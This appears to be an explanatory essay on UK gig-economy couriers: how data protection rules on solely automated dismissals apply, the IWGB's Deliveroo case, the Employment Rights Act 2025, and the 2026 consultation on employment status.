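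In 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced plans for a statutory code of practice on artificial intelligence and automated decisions, with a focus on recruitment. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the ICO's 2026 report on the subject drew on evidence from more than 30 employers and covered tools such as CV sifting and candidate scoring. Some of the ICO's expectations of recruiters may also apply to dismissals, since the same articles cover both, but an app company's decision to close an account raises different questions. Ricci points out that the ICO must consult before it issues the code, which would give unions a chance to ask for guidance on dismissals.

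### A hypothetical courier under the three sets of rules

Suppose a courier works for a delivery app under a contract that describes her as self-employed. The app requires a selfie, and the software wrongly finds that her face does not match her profile. Without any employee reviewing the case, it permanently closes her account and emails her that she has broken the rules on account sharing.

The old Article 22, the DPDI Bill and the DUA Act would all cover her, because the decision is solely automated and takes away her livelihood. If the app had only locked her out for an hour, the company could argue that the effect was not significant enough.

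Her position on the face check is also much the same under all three. Special category data includes biometric data used for identification, according to written evidence published by UK Parliament, so the stricter conditions apply. The company would need her explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. Consent must be freely given, and Dencik and colleagues cite scholars who doubt that it can be when an employer has so much more power than the worker. The company might instead argue that it was preventing unlawful work, but it would then also have to show that the automated decision was necessary for her contract or that the law required or authorised it. She could still argue that the company should never have left the decision to software alone.

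The software might instead close her account because it has calculated, using only location and delivery times, that she delivers too slowly. Under the old Article 22, the company would have needed one of the three exceptions, most likely that the automated decision was necessary for her contract. Under the Bill or the Act, it could rely on its legitimate interests. She would lose the argument that an automated dismissal was unnecessary, and with it a possible route to an order like the one the Amsterdam court made in April 2021.

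| | Old Article 22 | DPDI Bill | DUA Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software alone dismiss her over a face check? | Only under strict conditions | Only under strict conditions | Only under strict conditions |
| Can software alone dismiss her for slow deliveries? | Only with contractual necessity, explicit consent or legal authorisation | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, with safeguards |
| Can she ask for human review? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
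| When can the company refuse her access request? | If manifestly unfounded or excessive | If vexatious or excessive | If manifestly unfounded or excessive |
| Must the company do a full impact assessment of a high-risk system? | Yes | No, a lighter one | Yes |

She should ask for human review and make an access request at the same time. The access request should cover both photographs, the result of the comparison and any notes about her account. If the company says an employee checked the photographs before it dismissed her, she will need those records to argue that the check was not meaningful. If the company ignores her, she can complain to it and then to the ICO, or go to court.

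Even a successful request for review would not guarantee her a hearing or her account back, and data protection law gives her no equivalent of an unfair dismissal claim.

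## What does the IWGB want from employment law, and how much has it won?

The IWGB wants couriers and drivers to have the minimum wage, holiday pay, collective bargaining and protection from unfair dismissal, however their contracts are worded. It has won little of this from Parliament. In 2023 the union lost its long legal case for recognition at Deliveroo, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 did not change the rules on employment status. The government is now consulting on changes that would make it easier for couriers to prove limb (b) worker status, but that status would still not protect them from unfair dismissal.

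### The Deliveroo case

In November 2016, three months after the London strike, the IWGB asked Deliveroo to recognise it as the union for riders in Camden and Kentish Town. Deliveroo refused, so the union applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), which decided that the riders were not "workers" under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992.

The substitution clause mattered most. According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023), the contract gave riders a "broad and virtually unfettered right" to send someone else. The CAC checked whether this right was genuine and found that Deliveroo did not police or penalise riders' use of substitutes. It also found that riders could turn down orders or stay offline without losing their contracts, and could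 work for Deliveroo's competitors at the same time.

The IWGB challenged the decision in the High Court, which allowed it to argue only one ground, under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 11 protects the right to form and join trade unions. The union therefore had to proceed on the basis that riders were not workers under the ordinary definition, and ask the courts to stretch it to respect the riders' Article 11 rights. The High Court and the Court of Appeal refused, and the Supreme Court unanimously did the same on 21 November 2023.

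The Supreme Court held that the trade union rights in Article 11 belong only to people in an "employment relationship", which a court must judge by how the work is done in practice. It thought the riders' broad right to send a substitute was, on its face, "totally inconsistent" with such a relationship. The court added that Article 11 does not oblige a country to provide compulsory collective bargaining even for people in an employment relationship, so the IWGB could have lost the case even if it had won the argument about status. Riders would probably need Parliament to give them a right to bargain.

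The ruling did not decide whether riders are owed the minimum wage or holiday pay, which depend on a different statute. But Chambers (2023) noted that the court drew parallels with the tests for those rights, and thought the parallels might discourage speculative claims. Deliveroo's law firm, Lewis Silkin (2023), welcomed the "certainty" the ruling gave platforms whose workers can choose when they work.

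That certainty may not last. Deliveroo agreed in 2025 to step up its facial checks on riders, and a company that checks who is using an account can less easily say that it takes no interest in substitutes. But it could still let riders choose any substitute who registers and has the right to work in the UK, and a tribunal might well regard that as a broad right of substitution.

In its statement after the ruling, the IWGB did not ask Parliament for a specific change to the law. *'Bitterly disappointing': Supreme Court rules Deliveroo riders are not employees* (Davenport, 2023) quotes the union as saying that it would continue to make its case "using all avenues available to us", including under international law. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre pointed out that a case at the European Court of Human Rights would be against the UK government rather than Deliveroo. Such a case would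 also be difficult to win, given what the Supreme Court said about compulsory bargaining.

### The argument for single worker status

Single worker status would merge employees and limb (b) workers into one category with the same full rights, leaving out only the genuinely self-employed. The IWGB does not appear to have published a detailed proposal under that name, but its officers have asked for most of what it would provide. In its Deliveroo statement, the union called for fair pay and collective bargaining, and Marshall has complained that couriers lack a guaranteed minimum wage, holiday pay and pensions. Limb (b) status would be enough for all of these. Only protection from unfair dismissal, which Awaad has sought for private hire drivers, would require more than that status.

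Keith Ewing and John Hendy of the Institute of Employment Rights, a labour law think tank, made the case in more detail in evidence published by UK Parliament. They argued that labour law should in principle apply to everyone who works, except people genuinely running their own business. A driver who can't negotiate her fares and loses her income when the app locks her out needs protection from arbitrary dismissal about as much as a shop assistant does, and it is hard to see why her right to log off should deny her that protection.

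Some businesses also seem to undercut competitors by treating people with little autonomy as self-employed, according to the Fabian Society's *Employment Status* (2024). The Communication Workers Union (CWU), which represents postal workers, makes the same complaint about parcel delivery. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *ENDING BOGUS SELF-EMPLOYMENT* (2026) objects that Royal Mail employs its staff directly while its rivals avoid employer National Insurance, sick pay and holiday pay. However, Royal Mail owns eCourier, which is defending its own use of self-employed drivers against IWGB members.

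The number of people the change would help is harder to estimate. In an April 2026 Commons debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Single Status of Worker* (2026), an MP cited two figures, though neither measures how many people would win a claim. One was an official estimate that 1.6 million people worked in the gig economy by 2022. The other was the TUC's finding that about half of the 4 million people in insecure work were low-paid and self-employed. The MP said many in this group were unlikely to be genuinely self-employed.

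Merging the two categories would give Uber drivers, who are already limb (b) workers, protection from unfair dismissal. It would not by itself help Deliveroo riders, who currently fall outside both categories. To help them, Parliament would also have to move the line between workers and the self-employed, and stop companies from using a well-drafted contract clause to avoid it. The law professor Ewan McGaughey seems to have had this in mind when he called, in evidence to Parliament, for a single status "based on law, not contract".

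### The objections

Platforms mainly object that their couriers want flexibility. Just Eat said it works with over 70,000 self-employed couriers who choose when and how often to deliver, according to GPA's *[UK] 7,000 Just Eat couriers join employment tribunal to improve workers' rights*. IPSE, which represents freelancers and the self-employed, argued in 2018 that ending the flexibility of app work "would hinder more individuals than it helps". It cited a government study in which most gig workers were satisfied with gig work, particularly with their independence and flexibility.

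The IWGB calls the choice between flexibility and rights a "false dichotomy". Legally, it has a good point, because Uber's drivers became entitled to holiday pay and the minimum wage without having to work fixed shifts. The survey doesn't show that people would turn down holiday pay if they could still choose their hours.

But if platforms had to pay the minimum wage for the time couriers spend waiting, they might limit how many could log on at quiet times. In an earlier Just Eat experiment called Scoober, couriers could use company e-bikes and take breaks at a central hub, but they worked set shifts. Some couriers would prefer that arrangement, but others, such as students or people with a second job, would probably be worse off.

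A related objection is the cost to businesses. Pinsent Masons' *Individual Rights* (2025) advises businesses to work out what it would cost to give all workers the same rights as employees. Companies could pass some of the cost on to customers or offer less work. The union would probably answer that couriers already bear this cost through low pay. It said that a 2021 pay review found some Deliveroo riders earning as little as £2 an hour, although the lowest earnings are a poor guide to the average.

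The tax objection is that employment law has three statuses but tax law has only two, employee and self-employed. IPSE questioned whether the government was reforming rights before it had sorted out this mismatch. Leigh Day, the law firm acting for the eCourier drivers, tells them in *eCourier Drivers' Claim* that they can have workers' rights and remain self-employed for tax. That answers the objection well for limb (b) workers, but less completely for single worker status, under which a courier might have all the rights of an employee while the company paid no employer National Insurance for her. The government would have to accept that or change the tax rules too.

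IPSE says it has "mixed feelings" about the idea. In *What is a 'single worker status'*, written for IPSE, Toovey (2025) points out that the government would first have to define self-employment. If the definition were too narrow, genuine freelancers could lose work, because some clients might stop hiring them rather than risk taking on an employer's obligations.

### The IWGB and the Employment Rights Bill

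Labour came to power in 2024 with a promise to consult on a single worker status, but left it out of its Employment Rights Bill. Chango-Lopez complained that the Bill overlooked app workers, whom he described as among the most precarious and exploited people in society. When an MP asked in 2025 how the Bill would affect drivers and couriers, the minister Justin Madders replied that the effect would depend largely on their employment status (Parallel Parliament, *Temporary Employment*, 2025). The Bill would therefore do very little for self-employed couriers.

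A Commons select committee worried that the Bill could make matters worse, because as employees and workers became more expensive, companies would have more reason to use self-employed people. Labour Hub's *After the Employment Rights Bill* (2025) quotes the committee's warning that delay "risks more companies adopting a 'self-employment' model", and reports that the government promised only to look at the issue at some point.

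The IWGB does not appear to have published a detailed briefing on the Bill. Its clearest criticism came in August 2025, when 15 former eCourier drivers began their claim for worker status. In Leigh Day's *Gig economy claim launched on behalf of Royal Mail-operated eCourier drivers* (2025), Marshall said companies like eCourier had benefited from a lack of scrutiny and regulation. He said the Bill overlooked many of these problems, "leaving it down to workers to organise and firms like Leigh Day to litigate".

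Many eCourier drivers carry blood, test results and equipment between hospitals. They say the company directs their routes, monitors them and penalises them for turning down jobs. Leigh Day also says the drivers have to do the work personally. If the tribunal accepts these claims, their case is much stronger than that of the Deliveroo riders, who could refuse orders and send a substitute.

The claim also shows how slow litigation can be. Leigh Day's *Dozens of delivery drivers join legal claim against Royal Mail-operated eCourier* (2026) reports that the number of claimants had risen to 46 by February 2026, and it later passed 50. The tribunal listed a preliminary hearing for 26–28 August 2026, a year after the claim began. The drivers planned to ask at that hearing for deposit orders, which can require a party to pay a deposit to keep making an argument that the tribunal thinks has little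 reasonable prospect of success. Solicitors Journal's *Royal Mail faces tribunal hearing over drivers* reports that they wanted eCourier to pay £1,000 per driver for each of three arguments against worker status, about £150,000 in total. There appears to be no public report of the outcome.

In a larger case that does not involve the IWGB, more than 7,000 couriers claim to be employees or workers of Just Eat. Leigh Day's *Just Eat faces worker status test at Employment Tribunal next week* (2026) dates the status hearing from 5 May to 2 June 2026. The difference between the two groups' claims matters because only a finding that the couriers are employees could protect them from unfair dismissal.

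### What the 2025 Act gives, and to whom

Parliament passed the Employment Rights Act in December 2025. The change most relevant to dismissal cuts employees' qualifying period to six months. The government will also remove the cap on unfair dismissal compensation on 1 January 2027. CMS's *Employment rights reforms in 2026* (2026) gives the current cap as £118,223 or a year's salary, whichever is lower, so the limit for anyone on a courier's income is a year's pay.

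Limb (b) workers get some of the other new rights. Employers will have to offer guaranteed hours to zero-hours workers who in practice work regular hours, and pay workers whose shifts they cancel at short notice. According to Freshfields' *Employment Rights Bill*, the offers could reduce disputes over status but would be a notable administrative burden. It isn't obvious how such offers would work for a driver who has no shifts and logs on when she likes.

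Some of the Act's collective rights could be more useful to the IWGB's members. Employers must tell workers of their right to join a union, as rradar's *Informing workers about their right to join a trade union* explains. From October 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *Make Work Pay*, they also must not punish workers for taking official industrial action. But these rights are for workers, so a Deliveroo rider in the same position as those in the 2023 case would not have them.

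The Act does not appear to regulate algorithmic management directly. The rules on automated decisions are in the DUA Act, which also covers the self-employed. An employee dismissed by software can still claim unfair dismissal, but most app workers can't.

### The October 2026 consultation

On 14 October 2026 the government opened a consultation on employment status, which closes on 8 January 2027. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026) calls the proposals "targeted reforms". Single worker status remains a longer-term goal, according to Osborne Clarke's *Employment status*. The government has not said when any of the changes would take effect.

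The main proposal would make personal service less important. A tribunal would ask whether someone personally provides services "and/or" is under a significant level of direction or control. With "or", a courier under enough control could be a worker despite a substitution clause, whereas with "and" the clause could defeat her claim, as it does now. Osborne Clarke expects that control could be enough without personal service, so the government seems to intend "or".

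Tribunals would also presume that a claimant is a worker unless the company proved otherwise. This should help app workers, since the company holds most of the records of how it assigns and monitors their work. The presumption would not extend to employee status, and it would not change the burden of proof in disputes over a courier's pay or holiday pay.

Another proposal would let a tribunal impose an additional penalty on a company that denies someone's status after an earlier ruling in favour of colleagues in broadly similar circumstances. The government is also asking whether the Fair Work Agency, the new enforcement body for employment rights, should use its powers to bring proceedings or provide legal help in status cases. That could spare workers having to sue one by one.

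The penalty would depend on an earlier ruling, so a company could presumably avoid it by conceding or settling each case before judgment. By 2017 eCourier had conceded that it misclassified one IWGB member, but eight years later other members had to bring a new claim.

People who remain self-employed would get less. Some would have a right to a written statement of the work, the pay and how either side can end the arrangement. The government is also considering wider protection against blacklisting, and protection for people who act to avoid serious and imminent danger, which could matter to a rider who refuses to go out on icy roads. The government currently puts much of the responsibility for safety on riders. In UK Parliament's *Delivery Services* (2026), a minister said that companies should give gig workers information about risks, but that riders are responsible for following it and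 for the safety of their own vehicles.

The CWU called the consultation "a significant win". The IWGB does not appear to have published a response by early December 2026. IPSE had objected to similar ideas in 2018, saying the government was playing down substitution in favour of "the vague concept of 'control'".

### Would the proposals give a Deliveroo rider what the IWGB wants?

IPSE's complaint about vagueness also matters to riders, because the proposals would help them only if tribunals decided that Deliveroo controls them. The company would point to the CAC's findings that riders could refuse orders, stay offline and work for its competitors. The riders would reply that Deliveroo sets the fees, decides through software who gets each order, and can close their accounts. Companies have used software partly because it looks less like supervision, so if the new test does not treat control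 by an algorithm as control, the proposals could fail to help many of the people they seem designed for.

The government's own estimate suggests a fairly modest effect. Two weeks before the consultation opened, the Labour politician Jonathan Reynolds said that closing the loophole would give up to 100,000 workers the living wage (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds vows to close bogus self-employment loophole*). That is about 6% of the 1.6 million people officially estimated to work in the gig economy. The comparison is rough because some of them already have worker status and others may earn more than the living wage.

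A rider who did qualify for worker status could gain a lot. If she works 30 hours a week and earns £3 an hour less than the minimum wage, she would get another £90 a week and 5.6 weeks' paid holiday a year. But if the law did not count the time she spends waiting for orders, her pay would be divided over fewer hours, which would raise her calculated hourly rate and could remove much of the £90.

| | Self-employed now | Limb (b) worker under the proposals | Single worker status |
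|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage and holiday pay | No | Yes | Yes |
| Statutory union recognition | No | Only if the 1992 Act's definition also changes | Probably, if the new status covers the 1992 Act |
| Protection from unfair dismissal | No | No | Yes, after six months from January 2027 |
| Statutory redundancy pay | No | No | Yes, after a qualifying period |
| Human review of a solely automated dismissal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

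Union recognition is uncertain because the Deliveroo case depended on the definition of "worker" in the 1992 Act, but the main proposal concerns the limb (b) test in the Employment Rights Act 1996. If Parliament changed only the 1996 Act, riders could win holiday pay and still be unable to make Deliveroo negotiate with the IWGB.

The proposals fall furthest short of the union's demands on dismissal. A rider who had become a limb (b) worker could claim any unpaid wages and holiday pay if Deliveroo closed her account. She could ask for human review if software alone had made the decision, and bring a discrimination claim if she had evidence for one. But she could not ask a tribunal to decide whether Deliveroo had a fair reason to dismiss her, or whether it should have heard her side first.
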